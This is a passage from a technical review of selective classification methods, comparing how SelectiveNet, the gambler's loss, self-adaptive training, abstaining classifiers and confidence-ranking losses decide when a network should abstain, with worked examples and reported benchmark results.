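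These were the best published results in 2019, but other methods soon beat them. *Self-Adaptive Training* (2020) lists CIFAR-10 error rates at 90% coverage of 2.19% for Deep Gamblers and 1.93% for its own method. Both networks were also more accurate at full coverage, so part of their lead came from better classifiers. Gangrade, Kag and Saligrama (2020), in *Selective Classification via One-Sided Prediction*, judged that SelectiveNet and Deep Gamblers beat plain confidence thresholding only marginally.

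SelectiveNet can also abstain disproportionately often on rare classes, which the average error rate does not show. Pugnana and colleagues examined seven two-class datasets in which the rarer class made up at most a quarter of the cases. At 70% coverage, the rarer class's share of SelectiveNet's answered cases averaged only 0.375 times its share of all cases, the worst result of the 18 methods. At that ratio, if 20% of all loan applicants default, defaulters would make up only 7.5% of the applicants for whom the model gives an answer. The model would answer about 26% of the defaulters' applications and 81% of the others. Most methods had this bias to some degree. Selective risk treats all examples alike, so a model can easily lower it by rejecting a rare class with high losses.

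### Results on numbers

A learned selection head is more attractive for a network that predicts a number, because such a network has no softmax layer and so can't use softmax response. Geifman and El-Yaniv tested SelectiveNet on 1,030 samples of concrete, predicting each one's strength from its ingredients and age. They compared it with Monte Carlo dropout, which needed 200 runs of the network for each prediction. At 70% coverage, the mean squared error was 27.94 for SelectiveNet and 33.70 for dropout. At 50% coverage, it was 26.81 for SelectiveNet and 28.90 for dropout.

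The paper's table shows advantages of 7% to 17% at coverages of 80% and below. The text instead reports 26.81% to 30.48%, but those numbers are SelectiveNet's squared errors at 50% and 80% coverage, evidently copied from the wrong column.

Even these gains are small compared with the effect of ordinary training choices. In *Gumbel-Softmax Selective Networks*, Salem, Ahmed and colleagues (2022) repeated the concrete-strength experiment with a learning rate that decreased during training. SelectiveNet's error at 70% coverage was then 18.59. They attribute the improvement mainly to the learning rate, although they also split the data differently. The improvement is larger than SelectiveNet's original lead over dropout.

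Rubi and Katz provide broader evidence for selection heads in regression. The natural baseline for their model is to abstain when the predicted interval is wide. With the same predictions, ranking by the learned selection value gave lower error than ranking by width on all 20 datasets, and it closed a median of 59% of the gap between ranking by width and a perfect ranking. This comparison somewhat favours the selection head, because the predictor was optimized together with it. Compared with a separately trained interval model that abstains on wide intervals, their model did better on 16 datasets and worse on 3.

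They also tested whether joint training matters, as the story of Alice and Bob is meant to show. Training the selection head on a frozen predictor raised the error by a median of 5.6% and was worse on 15 of 18 datasets. But in the classification experiments of Mao and colleagues, the rejector trained in a second stage did best, so joint training does not always help.

SelectiveNet still does well on some tasks. Rubi and Katz reran it on the task of estimating age from about 172,000 photographs of faces. Its mean error fell from 7.26 years at full coverage to 6.29 at 70%. Their own model, which also has to learn intervals, had a mean error of 7.80 years at the same coverage.

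### When the training loss stops marking hard cases

SelectiveNet's selection head learns which inputs are hard only from their training losses. Mishra, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Prior Synchronization via SYNC Loss*, point out that this signal fades when a network fits nearly all its training examples. Suppose the target is 75%, so that the network can drop one of the four examples without a penalty. With the original losses, dropping the fourth lowers the selective risk from .90 to .20. After long training, the losses might be .01, .02, .01 and .03, and dropping the fourth lowers the risk only from .0175 to .0133. A similar unseen image might still be as hard for the network as before, but the training loss no longer shows this.

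Their measurements on CIFAR-100 fit this account. SelectiveNet's error rate was 10.38% when it answered the half of the test images with the highest selection values, and still 9.00% when it answered only the top tenth, so the selection head hardly ranked the images in that half by reliability. Ranking the same network's answers by softmax response, as *Towards Better Selective Classification* (2022) proposed, lowered the two error rates to 4.18% and 1.10%.

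SYNC loss brings softmax response into training. It adds one term to SelectiveNet's selective loss:

μ · (g − s^γ)²

Here s is the softmax response of the prediction head, μ is the weight of the term and γ is an exponent that the user chooses. If g is .95, s is .55 and γ is 1, the term equals .16μ. Training reduces it by lowering g and raising s, since the gradient reaches both heads. Mishra and colleagues describe this as calibrating the two scores. But the term contains no label, so it can make the scores agree without making either match the frequency of correct answers.

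There is also a problem with the explanation. If the network classifies an example correctly, the softmax response is the probability given to the correct class. The cross-entropy ℓ is then −log s, so

s = e^(−ℓ)

Two correctly classified training images with losses of .01 and .05 have softmax responses of .99 and .95, so for such images softmax response contains the same information as the loss. The benefit probably comes from how the new term uses this information. SelectiveNet's own loss pushes the selection values of both images towards 1, whereas SYNC gives them separate targets of .99 and .95, so the selection head can learn to rank them.

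The table shows each network's error rate at 50% coverage when its answers are ranked by its selection head and when they are ranked by softmax response. ImageNet-100 is a 100-category subset of ImageNet, and Stanford Cars contains photographs of car models.

| Dataset | SelectiveNet, selection head | SelectiveNet, softmax response | SYNC, selection head | SYNC, softmax response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
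| CIFAR-100 | 10.38% | 4.18% | 3.96% | 3.52% |
| ImageNet-100 | 5.51% | 4.51% | 3.25% | 5.60% |
| Stanford Cars | 15.53% | 15.43% | 15.26% | 15.17% |

SYNC clearly improves the selection head on the first two datasets. On ImageNet-100, its selection head outperforms softmax response from either network, so it has learned something that softmax response does not provide. On Stanford Cars, the differences are smaller than the variation between runs.

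The gain depends on γ. The two SYNC results for CIFAR-100 come from different networks, with γ at 0.5 for the selection head and 2.5 for softmax response. With γ at 2.5, the selection head's error rate at 60% coverage was 12.83%, worse than the original SelectiveNet's 10.93%. Mishra and colleagues compare the methods with an ordinary classifier only at full coverage, where SYNC was about one percentage point better on CIFAR-100. Their results therefore do not show how much SYNC improves on the simplest baseline, softmax response from a network with no selection head.

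### Soft weights and hard decisions

A selection value acts as a weight during training, but in use the model answers only if the value is above a threshold, here .5. In the batch of four, a fourth value of .60 gives a coverage of 90% and a selective risk of .67 during training. In use, the model answers all four examples, and the average loss is .90. At .42, the value that minimizes the selective loss, the model answers only three, so coverage is 75% instead of the 85.5% used in the training loss. Real networks show such gaps too. Geifman and El-Yaniv correct the coverage by moving the threshold after training, but the network has still learned from partly answered examples.

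Salem and colleagues instead make a hard decision for each example during training. They treat g as the probability of answering and draw the decision at random. The model answers if

log g + G₁ > log(1 − g) + G₂

where G₁ and G₂ are random numbers from the Gumbel distribution, each computed as −log(−log u) from a number u drawn evenly between 0 and 1. With this particular noise, the model answers with probability exactly g. A yes-or-no decision has no usable slope, so the gradient comes from a smooth version:

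1 / (1 + e^(−d/τ))

Here d is the left side of the inequality minus the right side, and τ is a temperature. The temperature starts high, at 30 in the concrete experiment, and falls during training, which brings the smooth version closer to the hard decision.

With the draw, the batch of four has only two possible outcomes. If the model answers the fourth example, the selective loss is .90. If it declines, the selective risk is .20 and the penalty is .72, for a total of .92. A value of .42 now gives an average of these two totals, rather than the .61 it gave as a soft weight.

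On the concrete data at 70% coverage, this method had a mean squared error of 16.17, compared with 18.59 for SelectiveNet, though the results varied by about 2 between runs. The gain was clearer for California house prices, where the average error at 60% coverage was about $33,800 with the new method and $39,900 with SelectiveNet. On ImageNet-100, accuracy rose from 88.68% to 89.76% at 90% coverage, but there was almost no difference at 60% coverage and below. The mismatch seems to matter more for predicting numbers than for classifying images.

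### What a selection value means

With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, SelectiveNet's ideal selection value is 1 for every input whose expected loss is below the cutoff and 0 for every input above it. These values separate the inputs into two groups but do not rank the inputs within either group. A real network's values do vary within each group, and moving the threshold relies on that variation, but the loss does not require it.

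The cutoff also applies to cross-entropy, which can rank inputs differently from the chance of an error when there are more than two classes. Suppose one input has two possible classes with probabilities of .6 and .4, and another has one class at .7 and six at .05 each. A perfect prediction head has an expected cross-entropy of .67 on the first and 1.15 on the second. SelectiveNet would select the first input before the second, although the second answer is more likely to be correct.

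Geifman and El-Yaniv tested selection heads at coverages other than the ones they were trained for. At 70% coverage on CIFAR-10, the network trained for 70% had an error rate of 0.32%, softmax response had 0.42%, and the network trained for 90% had 0.51%. Smaller differences between the training and test coverage did little harm. At 80% coverage, the network trained for 90% even had the lowest error, 0.79%, compared with 0.86% for the one trained for 80%.

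The selection value depends on the target, so it is not a probability of being correct. In the batch of four, the fourth example's prediction and loss are the same at all three targets, but its best selection value is 0 when the target is 80%, .42 when it is 90%, and .86 when it is 100%.

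## Adding an abstain class to the classifier

SelectiveNet uses a separate head to decide whether to answer. The three losses below instead add an abstain output to the classifier's m class outputs, as Mozannar and Sontag's cost-based loss does, and all m + 1 outputs share one softmax. The ideal abstain score is the same for every input in Mozannar and Sontag's loss, but in these three losses it is larger for inputs that are hard to classify or whose labels look wrong.

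### Betting with a reserve

Ziyin, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Gamblers*, treat classification as a horse race. Each class is a horse, and the network is a gambler who divides a stake of 1. The gambler bets b_i on class i and holds back a reserve b_0. A bet on the winner pays o times its amount, every other bet pays nothing, and the reserve keeps its value. If y is the true class, the gambler ends up with o · b_y + b_0, and training maximizes the average of

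log(o · b_y + b_0)

Dividing the expression inside the logarithm by o changes the loss only by a constant, so training can instead minimize −log(b_y + b_0/o), which is called the gambler's loss. When the reserve b_0 is zero, this is ordinary cross-entropy.

Suppose there are ten classes and the payoff is 2. The top class has a probability of .9, and the other nine share the rest equally. The table compares four ways to divide the stake.

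| Division of the stake | Result if the top class wins | Result if another class wins | Average log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything in reserve | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Everything on the top class | 2 | 0 | −∞ |
| Bets equal to the probabilities | 1.8 | .02 | .15 |
| .8 on the top class, .2 in reserve | 1.8 | .2 | .37 |

The bets in the last two rows return the same amount when the top class is correct, but the bet with a reserve loses much less when the top class is wrong.

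The gambler has a real choice between betting and holding money in reserve only when the payoff o is between 1 and the number of classes m. If o is 1 or less, even a winning bet returns no more than the same money held in reserve, so the gambler should never bet. If o is m or more, the gambler can replace the reserve with equal bets on all classes and never do worse. For example, with ten classes and a payoff of 12, the gambler can split a reserve of .2 into ten bets of .02, one of which always returns .24.

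### The best reserve

Let W_i be the amount of money the gambler has after class i wins. Adding a little money to bet i raises the average of log W_i at the rate o · p_i/W_i, and adding it to the reserve raises the average at the rate Σ p_j/W_j. At the best division, the bets and reserve that hold money all have the same rate, and none of the empty ones has a higher rate. This shared rate is 1, because the average of the rates, weighted by the amounts held, is Σ p_i · W_i/W_i = 1.

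Suppose that only the top class, with probability p, gets a bet. Its rate is 1, so W = o · p when it wins. When any other class wins, only the reserve is left and W = b_0. The condition for the reserve is then

1/o + (1 − p)/b_0 = 1

b_0 = o · (1 − p)/(o − 1)

For o = 2, the gambler bets 2p − 1 and holds back 2(1 − p) when p is above .5. The bet is .8 at p = .9 and falls to .2 at p = .6. When p is .5 or lower, the gambler holds everything back.

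The ideal reserve b_0 therefore orders inputs exactly as the top class probability p does when p is above one half, and p can be recovered as 1 − b_0/2. All inputs with p below one half have a reserve of 1, so they tie. The softmax response of a perfectly trained cross-entropy network would provide the same ranking without these ties.

For payoffs above 2, ranking by the reserve can give the wrong order, because splitting a bet between two classes can be better than holding the money. The best CIFAR-10 network of Ziyin and colleagues used a payoff of o = 2.2. At that payoff, if an image is certainly a cat or a dog, with a probability of .5 each, betting half on each returns 1.1 whichever is correct, so the best reserve is 0. An image with one class at .9 and the other nine sharing the rest equally has a best reserve of .18. Ranking by the reserve therefore puts the cat-or-dog image ahead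 of the image with a 90% chance of a correct answer. *Learning Not to Learn in the Presence of Noisy Labels* (2020), a follow-up on the gambler's loss, gives the one-bet formula for every payoff between 1 and m, but above 2 the formula can fail unless the remaining probability is spread fairly evenly over the other classes.

### A better representation?

Ziyin and colleagues acknowledge that one can calculate the ideal reserve from the class probabilities without training a network for it. They argue that the core of the method is a better hidden representation (the features the network computes before its output layer) rather than the learned rejection score.

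Their evidence comes from MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. They plotted the features of two networks with t-SNE, which arranges high-dimensional data on a plane. In the ordinary network's plot, 4 overlapped with 9, 3 with 5, and 2 with 7, while the plot for the network trained with the gambler's loss had wide gaps between the digits. For that network, ranking answers by softmax response rejected almost the same images as ranking them by the reserve. This agrees with the formula and suggests that a user could discard the abstain output after training. The plots are weaker evidence, since they show one small network per loss and t-SNE does not preserve distances reliably.

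The loss does change what the network learns from each example. Under cross-entropy, the gradient pushes up the raw output of the labelled class with a strength of 1 − b_y. Under the gambler's loss, the strength is

b_y · (1 − D)/D, where D = b_y + b_0/o

Suppose the network assigns probability .8 to one class, .199 to the reserve and .001 to the labelled class, with o = 2. The gradient on the labelled class's logit has size .999 under cross-entropy and .009 under the gambler's loss. The gambler's loss mainly raises the reserve's probability instead, so the network learns little from labels to which it assigns very low probability.

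The same property can stop training. An untrained network with ten classes gives each about the same probability, so at any payoff below 10 the loss is lowest when the network bets nothing. Once the reserve is close to 1, the class outputs receive almost no gradient. On CIFAR-10, networks with payoffs below 6.3 learned to abstain on every input. Ziyin and colleagues therefore trained them with cross-entropy for the first 100 epochs, or passes through the training data, before switching to the gambler's loss.

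One of their results supports the view that the gain does not come from the reserve itself. On the photographs of cats and dogs, the best single network used a payoff of 2 with two classes. At that payoff, a reserve of .2 returns exactly as much as a bet of .1 on each class, so the loss does not favour any particular reserve. The network's error rate at 90% coverage was still 0.59%, compared with a published 1.10% for softmax response, and an incentive to hold back cannot explain that difference.

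### Targets that move away from the label

The gambler's loss never tells the network directly which training examples it should decline. *Self-Adaptive Training* adds such a signal by storing a target for each training image. Let t be the target weight on the image's label, q_y the network's output for that label and q_⊥ its abstain output. The target starts at 1, and each epoch moves it slightly towards the network's own prediction:

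t ← .99 · t + .01 · q_y

The loss gives the freed weight to the abstain output:

−t · log q_y − (1 − t) · log q_⊥

Suppose someone has labelled a photograph of a cat "dog". The network has learned from other images what dogs look like, so it keeps giving this label a probability of .05, whereas it keeps giving the label "dog" .95 on a photograph of a dog.

| Updates | Cat labelled "dog": weight on label | Cat labelled "dog": weight on abstaining | Correctly labelled dog: weight on abstaining |
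|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | .991 | .010 | .001 |
| 2 | .981 | .019 | .001 |
| 50 | .625 | .375 | .020 |
| 100 | .398 | .602 | .032 |
| 300 | .097 | .903 | .048 |

From the 75th update, the loss puts more weight on abstaining from the mislabelled cat than on calling it a dog. The correct label keeps at least 95% of its weight throughout.

This works only if the network does not fit the wrong label too early. At the start t is 1, so the loss is ordinary cross-entropy on the label "dog". If the network memorized that label at once and gave it a probability of .99, the target would never fall below .99. The method therefore assumes that a network learns patterns shared by many images before it memorizes individual exceptions. *Self-Adaptive Training* supports this assumption with an ordinary network trained on CIFAR-10 with 40% of the images randomly relabelled. Early in training,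 the network's predictions matched the true labels on about 80% of the training images, although only about 60% of the labels were reliable. Later in training, it fitted the wrong labels too.

The paper has a second version for noisy labels, without an abstain output. It moves the freed weight to the classes that the network predicts, so the target can change from "dog" to "cat". The labels stay unchanged for 60 epochs, and then each update replaces a tenth of the target. With 40% noise, accuracy on clean test images was 92.64%. Starting the updates at epoch 20 lowered accuracy to 89.58%, and waiting until epoch 100 lowered it to 88.83%. Replacing only a hundredth at each update gave 84.38%, because at least 24% of the original label remained after all 200 epochs. These slowest updates doubled the number of errors, although the paper describes the method as insensitive to these settings.

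The selective classification experiments use clean labels and start the updates immediately. The abstain output then marks images that the network is slow to learn, rather than mislabelled ones.

The abstain output also depends on the length of training. If a network cannot memorize and always gives the best outputs for its current targets, a label with a true probability of .9 and a current target of t gets an output of .9t. This is below t, so the target shrinks by 0.1% per epoch, to .74 after 300 epochs and .37 after 1,000. For a label with a true probability of .6, the target is .30 after 300 epochs and .02 after 1,000. More certain labels keep more of their weight, which helps the ranking, but the abstain output is not a probability of error.

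### The CIFAR-10 results

The table gives error rates on CIFAR-10 from the papers of 2019 and 2020, all for networks of the same general type, VGG-16.

| Coverage | Self-adaptive training | Gambler's loss | SelectiveNet | Softmax response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 6.05% | 6.12% | 6.79% | 6.79% |
| 95% | 3.37% | 3.49% | 4.16% | 4.55% |
| 80% | 0.67% | 0.66% | 0.86% | 1.05% |
| 70% | 0.34% | 0.43% | 0.32% | 0.42% |

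At 95% coverage, the gambler's loss and SelectiveNet both made about a quarter fewer errors than softmax response. Their error rates differed by 0.12 points, which is less than the standard deviation of 0.15 reported for the gambler's loss. Part of their advantage over softmax response comes from better classifiers, which made about 10% fewer errors at full coverage. At 70% coverage, the gambler's loss no longer made fewer errors than softmax response, and SelectiveNet had the lowest error rate.

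The softmax response figures come from the older network in the SelectiveNet paper. Neither *Self-Adaptive Training* nor Ziyin and colleagues report error rates for softmax response on their own CIFAR-10 networks, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the ranking from that of the classifier.

Choosing the payoff is also difficult. Ziyin and colleagues used 2,000 validation images to pick the best payoff for each coverage. At 95% coverage, this selected o = 6.0 and gave an error rate of 3.76%, worse than the 3.49% of the single network with o = 2.2. At 70% coverage and an error rate of 0.43%, the network would make only about six errors on the validation set, too few to distinguish between payoffs.

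### Abstaining from wrong labels

When labels are noisy, abstention can instead keep the network from learning from suspicious examples during training. After training, the network answers every input, so the measure of success is accuracy at full coverage on clean test data.

*Learning Not to Learn in the Presence of Noisy Labels* tested the gambler's loss in this role. According to the paper, the network first learns the common patterns, then reaches a plateau where it fits the correct labels but not the wrong ones, and finally memorizes the wrong ones. Test accuracy is highest on the plateau, and the formula for the best reserve predicts the training loss there. If a share a of the labels is correct, the loss is −log a on a correct label and −log((1 − a)/(o − 1)) on a wrong one. With half the labels correct and o = 9.99, these are .69 and 2.89, for an average of 1.79. Stopping at the predicted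 loss gave an accuracy of 98.0% on MNIST after 18 epochs. Stopping when accuracy on held-out data no longer improved gave 79.7% after 115 epochs. Stopping at the predicted loss requires knowing the noise rate.

Without early stopping, the plain gambler's loss reached 46.7% accuracy on MNIST with 80% noise, compared with 21.7% for cross-entropy, but it did not help on CIFAR-10 with 50% noise (40.6%, compared with 41.1%). Changing the payoff with the network's confidence in each example raised accuracy to 95.0% on MNIST and 51.9% on CIFAR-10. This schedule sets the payoff to 10 when the bets are spread evenly over ten classes and lowers it towards 1 as they concentrate on one class. The CIFAR-10 networks were weak. Even with 20% noise, cross-entropy reached only 52.7%, whereas an ordinary network with early stopping in *Self-Adaptive Training* reached 85.57%.

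Sunil Thulasidasan and colleagues designed the deep abstaining classifier for noisy labels in 2019. With s_y = q_y/(1 − q_⊥) again as the recovered probability of the label, the loss is

(1 − q_⊥) · (−log s_y) + α · log(1/(1 − q_⊥))

The first term is cross-entropy, which the network can reduce by abstaining, and the second is the penalty for doing so. For an example with cross-entropy H, the best abstain output is 1 − α/H if H is greater than α, and 0 otherwise, so α acts as a cutoff on cross-entropy. As with SelectiveNet, cross-entropy can rank inputs differently from the chance of an error. Inputs below the cutoff all get 0, so the abstain output can't rank them against each other.

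Training begins with several epochs of ordinary learning, after which α starts low and rises in equal steps. Suppose the network gives a wrong label a probability of .05, so that H = 3. The best abstain output is .90 when α = .3, .67 when α = 1 and 0 when α = 3. As α rises from .3 to 3, the wrong label's weight therefore rises from a tenth of normal to its full value. The schedule relies on the network learning enough from the clean examples while α is low to avoid fitting the wrong labels later. *Global explainability of a deep abstaining classifier* (2025) still uses this loss, with a separate α for each of several tasks.

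On CIFAR-10 with 40% noise, *Self-Adaptive Training* lists an accuracy of 90.71% for the deep abstaining classifier, compared with 81.82% for an ordinary network with early stopping and 92.64% for its own method.

Moustafa, Elsafty and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizing Abstention for Noise-Robust Learning in Medical Image Segmentation*, applied the loss to video frames from cataract surgery, in which the network assigns a class to every pixel. With 15% noise, the abstention rate rose sharply after the first epochs and then fell almost to zero, as the rising penalty would suggest. They consider this a weakness, because the network can then overfit to wrong labels. An earlier variant replaces the penalty with

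α · (expected noise rate − abstention rate in the batch)²

This variant keeps the network abstaining, but it did not improve the results. With 25% noise, the overlap between predicted and true regions, averaged over classes, was 52.3% for cross-entropy, 60.6% for the original deep abstaining classifier and 58.2% for the variant. The original was also ahead at every lower noise level above zero. Most of the benefit may therefore come from abstaining early in training, before α has risen far.

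Moustafa and colleagues designed their own penalty, which is zero when the abstain output equals the expected noise rate, and combined it with other base losses. With a noise-resistant form of cross-entropy and 15% noise, abstention settled at about 15%, but the overlap did not improve (64.4%, compared with 64.8% without abstention). At 25% noise, the overlap rose from 55.7% without abstention to 59.5% with it. The penalty requires an estimate of the noise rate, and all the noise in these experiments was artificial.

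Systematic labelling mistakes are harder to detect than random ones. If annotators label every truck seen from behind as a car, the network can learn this as easily as a correct pattern, and the loss does not push it to abstain. The later journal version of *Self-Adaptive Training* tested a milder case on CIFAR-10, relabelling 40% of trucks as cars, birds as aeroplanes, deer as horses and cats as dogs. This made only 16% of all labels wrong, but accuracy was 90.45%, lower than the 92.64% with 40% random noise. The gambler's loss also has the same problem with such pairs as with the coin toss between cat and dog. When two labels share all the probability and the payoff is above 2, the ideal reserve is zero, however evenly the probability is split.

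## Losses that rank answers by how likely they are to be correct

The selection heads and abstain outputs described so far are trained to decide whether to answer, and any ranking of the answers is a by-product. A loss can instead train the ranking directly, by raising the confidence of reliable answers above that of unreliable ones. This requires knowing which answers are reliable, but a modern network ends up classifying almost all its training examples correctly, which leaves few errors to rank below the correct answers. Researchers have therefore looked for other signals of reliability, such as the errors the network made earlier in training.

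### Learning from past errors

Moon, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Confidence-Aware Learning for Deep Neural Networks*, keep a record c for each training example: the share of times so far that the network has classified it correctly. Every example comes up once per epoch, so an example that the network got right in nine of ten epochs has a record of .9. Their Correctness Ranking Loss compares two examples, i and j, with confidences κᵢ and κⱼ. If i has the better record, the loss is

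max(0, (cᵢ − cⱼ) − (κᵢ − κⱼ))

If two examples have equal records, the loss is zero. Suppose instead that one has a record of .9 and a confidence of .95, and the other has a record of .4 and a confidence of .80. The records differ by .50 and the confidences by .15, so the loss is .50 − .15 = .35. Training reduces the loss by raising the first confidence and lowering the second.

The full training loss is

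cross-entropy + λ · ranking loss

where λ sets the weight of the ranking term. Moon and colleagues set λ to 1 without tuning it. A batch of 128 examples contains 8,128 possible pairs, which would be expensive to compare at every step. They therefore pair each example only with the next one in the batch, and the last with the first, which gives 128 pairs. The network needs no extra output, and after training it answers in a single run with softmax response as its confidence score.

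### What the margin does

The margin, which is the gap in confidence that the loss requires, is the difference in records, cᵢ − cⱼ. The table shows the loss for records of .9 and .4 at different confidences.

| Confidence of the example with record .9 | Confidence of the example with record .4 | Gap | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| .80 | .95 | −.15 | .65 |
| .95 | .80 | .15 | .35 |
| .90 | .40 | .50 | 0 |
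| .70 | .20 | .50 | 0 |
| .99 | .20 | .79 | 0 |

In the second row, the two confidences are already in the right order, so a ranking loss without a margin would be zero and would not change either one. The records are shares between 0 and 1, like the confidences, so the margin also sets how far apart the two confidences should be. The loss therefore affects their values as well as their order.

The ranking loss does not determine those values, however. The last three rows all have zero loss because the loss requires only a minimum gap between the two confidences, whatever their level. In the fourth row, both confidences are .20 below the records, and the ranking loss does not correct this because only cross-entropy affects the level.

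The required gap can also be impossible to reach. With ten classes, softmax response is never below .1, so two confidences can differ by at most .9. With two classes, they can differ by at most .5, so a pair with records of 1 and .2, which requires a gap of .8, always has a loss of at least .3.

Cross-entropy also limits the effect of the ranking term, because it pushes the probability of every training label towards 1. For a correctly classified example with confidence κ, the slope of cross-entropy pushes κ up with a strength of 1/κ, which is 1.25 at κ = .80. With λ = 1, each unsatisfied pair with an easier neighbour pushes κ down with a strength of 1. Every example belongs to two pairs, so at κ = .80 two easier neighbours outweigh cross-entropy, but one does not. At κ = .5, the forces balance at 2 each. The ranking term can therefore keep a hard training example from reaching a confidence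 near 1, but by itself it cannot push a correctly classified example below .5.

### Results on images

Moon and colleagues trained each network five times. The table gives the mean AURC, multiplied by 1,000, with its standard deviation, and the mean expected calibration error (ECE). Monte Carlo dropout ran the network 50 times on each image.

| Dataset and network | AURC, cross-entropy | AURC, ranking loss | AURC, Monte Carlo dropout | ECE, cross-entropy | ECE, ranking loss | ECE, Monte Carlo dropout |
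|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 7.10 ± .31 | 6.78 ± .18 | 6.72 ± .28 | 5.20% | 1.24% | 1.11% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-110 | 9.11 ± .44 | 6.02 ± .26 | 5.48 ± .19 | 4.46% | 1.23% | 1.45% |
| SVHN, ResNet-110 | 8.02 ± .76 | 4.25 ± .12 | 4.99 ± .35 | 2.79% | 0.85% | 0.65% |
| CIFAR-100, VGG-16 | 77.33 ± 1.15 | 71.83 ± .47 | 77.36 ± 1.15 | 19.81% | 13.86% | 3.37% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-110 | 87.24 ± 1.21 | 73.59 ± 1.39 | 75.47 ± 1.07 | 16.58% | 11.52% | 5.35% |
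| CIFAR-100, DenseNet | 71.75 ± .89 | 61.77 ± 1.07 | 66.92 ± 1.45 | 12.67% | 8.59% | 5.59% |

On CIFAR-10 with VGG-16, the improvement in AURC is about one standard deviation, so it is weak evidence of a better ranking. With ResNet-110, the improvement is many times the standard deviation. Accuracy fell slightly, from 94.11% to 94.00%, so the gain must come from the order of the answers. The calibration results are clear for both networks, because ECE varied by at most 0.2 points between runs.

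The gains in AURC are larger on CIFAR-100, but part of them comes from better classifiers. DenseNet's accuracy rose from 75.39% to 76.82%. Moon and colleagues also report the AURC minus the lowest possible value at the same error rate, which improved by 6.1, while the AURC itself improved by 10.0. About 60% of the AURC gain therefore came from better ordering.

The ranking loss had a lower AURC than Monte Carlo dropout in seven of the nine combinations of dataset and network, with a fiftieth of the computation per image, though Monte Carlo dropout ranked answers better on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-110. On CIFAR-100, the ranking loss ranked answers better, but Monte Carlo dropout had a much lower calibration error.

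The other main competing method averages the outputs of several copies of the network saved during training. With 30 copies, it had a lower AURC than the ranking loss in seven of nine cases. Against a smaller set of methods, which included the same average with only ten copies, the ranking loss did best in six cases, although the paper's text gives the number as seven.

The ranking loss can help or hurt an ensemble, a group of separately trained networks, depending on its weight λ. On CIFAR-10, an ensemble of five ordinary VGG-16 networks had an AURC of 4.45, much better than the 6.78 of a single network trained with the ranking loss. Training all five with the ranking loss at λ = 1 worsened the ensemble's AURC to 5.21, but halving λ improved it to 4.32. Ensembles benefit from differences between their members, and Moon and colleagues suspect that a strong ranking term makes the networks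 too similar.

The choice of confidence score also matters. Moon and colleagues tried the difference between the two largest class probabilities in place of softmax response, both in the loss and as the final score. On CIFAR-10 with VGG-16, this gave an AURC of 7.13, no better than the 7.10 of cross-entropy, although the paper concludes that the method helps with every score.

### Does training history measure reliability?

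The method assumes that an example's record is roughly proportional to the chance of classifying it correctly. To support this, Moon and colleagues show that CIFAR-10 images with high records contained whole objects against clear backgrounds, while those with low records often contained only part of an object or several objects together. They also cite earlier findings that networks learn easy examples sooner and forget hard ones more often.

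They acknowledge that a record is not a proper estimate of a probability, because the observations are not independent. Each epoch tests almost the same network as the one before, and an example that the network has learned usually stays learned. In the simplest case, the network gets an example wrong until epoch t₀ and right ever after. Its record after t epochs is then

c = (t − t₀)/t

The table applies this to two examples.

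| Epoch | Record if learned at epoch 10 | Record if learned at epoch 100 | Required gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | .93 | .33 | .60 |
| 300 | .97 | .67 | .30 |

The required gap halves even though neither example has become easier or harder since epoch 150. The order of the records stays the same. Training history is therefore more reliable for ordering examples than for estimating probabilities, which weakens the case for a margin in probability units.

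Records can also overstate how accurate the model will be on new inputs. A VGG-16 network that another research group trained on CIFAR-100 classified 95.56% of its training images correctly, but only 65.96% of held-out images. If most training examples have records near 1, the ranking loss requires only small gaps between their confidences and leaves those confidences high. This may explain why the calibration error stays between 8.6% and 13.9% on CIFAR-100.

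As the network fits more examples, fewer pairs provide a training signal. If 90% of the examples have a perfect record, 81% of random pairs are ties with zero loss, and a batch of 128 has about 24 useful pairs. If 98% have a perfect record, the batch has about five.

The slope of the loss is the same for every pair that hasn't met its margin, although Moon and colleagues intended the margin to make the network learn more from pairs with very different records. The loss pushes apart the confidences of two examples with records of .98 and .97 as strongly as those of two with records of .9 and .4, but it stops pushing the first pair once their confidences differ by .01. After 100 epochs, a difference of .01 in their records is a single correct answer, which may be due to chance.

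The experiments vary λ and the confidence score, but they do not replace the records with another signal or remove the margin. They therefore show that the loss works as a whole, but not how much of the gain comes from the records and how much from keeping confidence low in general.

### Predicting the probability of the true class

A year earlier, Corbière, Thome and colleagues (2019), in *Addressing Failure Prediction by Learning Model Confidence*, proposed ConfidNet, which leaves the classifier unchanged and trains a second network to estimate how reliable its answers are. The second network learns to predict the true class probability, which is the classifier's softmax output for the correct label. If the classifier gives "dog" a probability of .95 and "cat" .03 on a photograph of a cat, the softmax response is .95, but the true class probability is .03.

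If a model gives the true class a probability above 1/2, its answer is correct, because no other class can have more. With K classes, a true class probability below 1/K means that the answer is wrong, because some other class must have more. Between these limits, a wrong answer can have a higher true class probability than a correct one. With ten classes, for example, an answer is correct if the true class has .30 and the other nine share the rest equally, but wrong if the true class has .48 and another class has .52. Corbière and colleagues found little overlap in practice between the true class probabilities of correct and wrong answers, probably because their networks were overconfident and gave the true class a probability close to 1 when right and close to 0 when wrong.

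The true class is unknown when the model is in use, so ConfidNet has to predict this probability from the image. It takes the classifier's internal features, passes them through five layers and outputs a number ĉ between 0 and 1. The loss over N training examples is

(1/N) · Σ (ĉᵢ − pᵢ)²

where pᵢ is the true class probability of example i. Training has two stages. The first freezes the classifier and trains only the new layers. The second also adjusts a copy of the layers that compute the features, while the original keeps making the predictions. *Confidence Estimation via Auxiliary Models* (2020), an extended version of the work, reports that adding further layers to ConfidNet did not change its performance.

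### Regression against ranking

Corbière's doctoral thesis, *Robust Deep Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2022), compares several losses for the same confidence network on CIFAR-10. The main measure is AUPR-Error. Answers are flagged starting with the least confident, and AUPR-Error is the average share of flagged answers that are wrong as the threshold moves to catch more of the errors. Higher values are better.

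| Loss for the confidence network | AUPR-Error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error on the true class probability | .499 | .921 |
| Squared error on its ratio to softmax response | .488 | .921 |
| Cross-entropy on correct or wrong | .480 | .919 |
| Focal loss on correct or wrong | .478 | .919 |
| Ranking loss, correct above wrong | .440 | .915 |
| No confidence network, softmax response | .454 | .915 |

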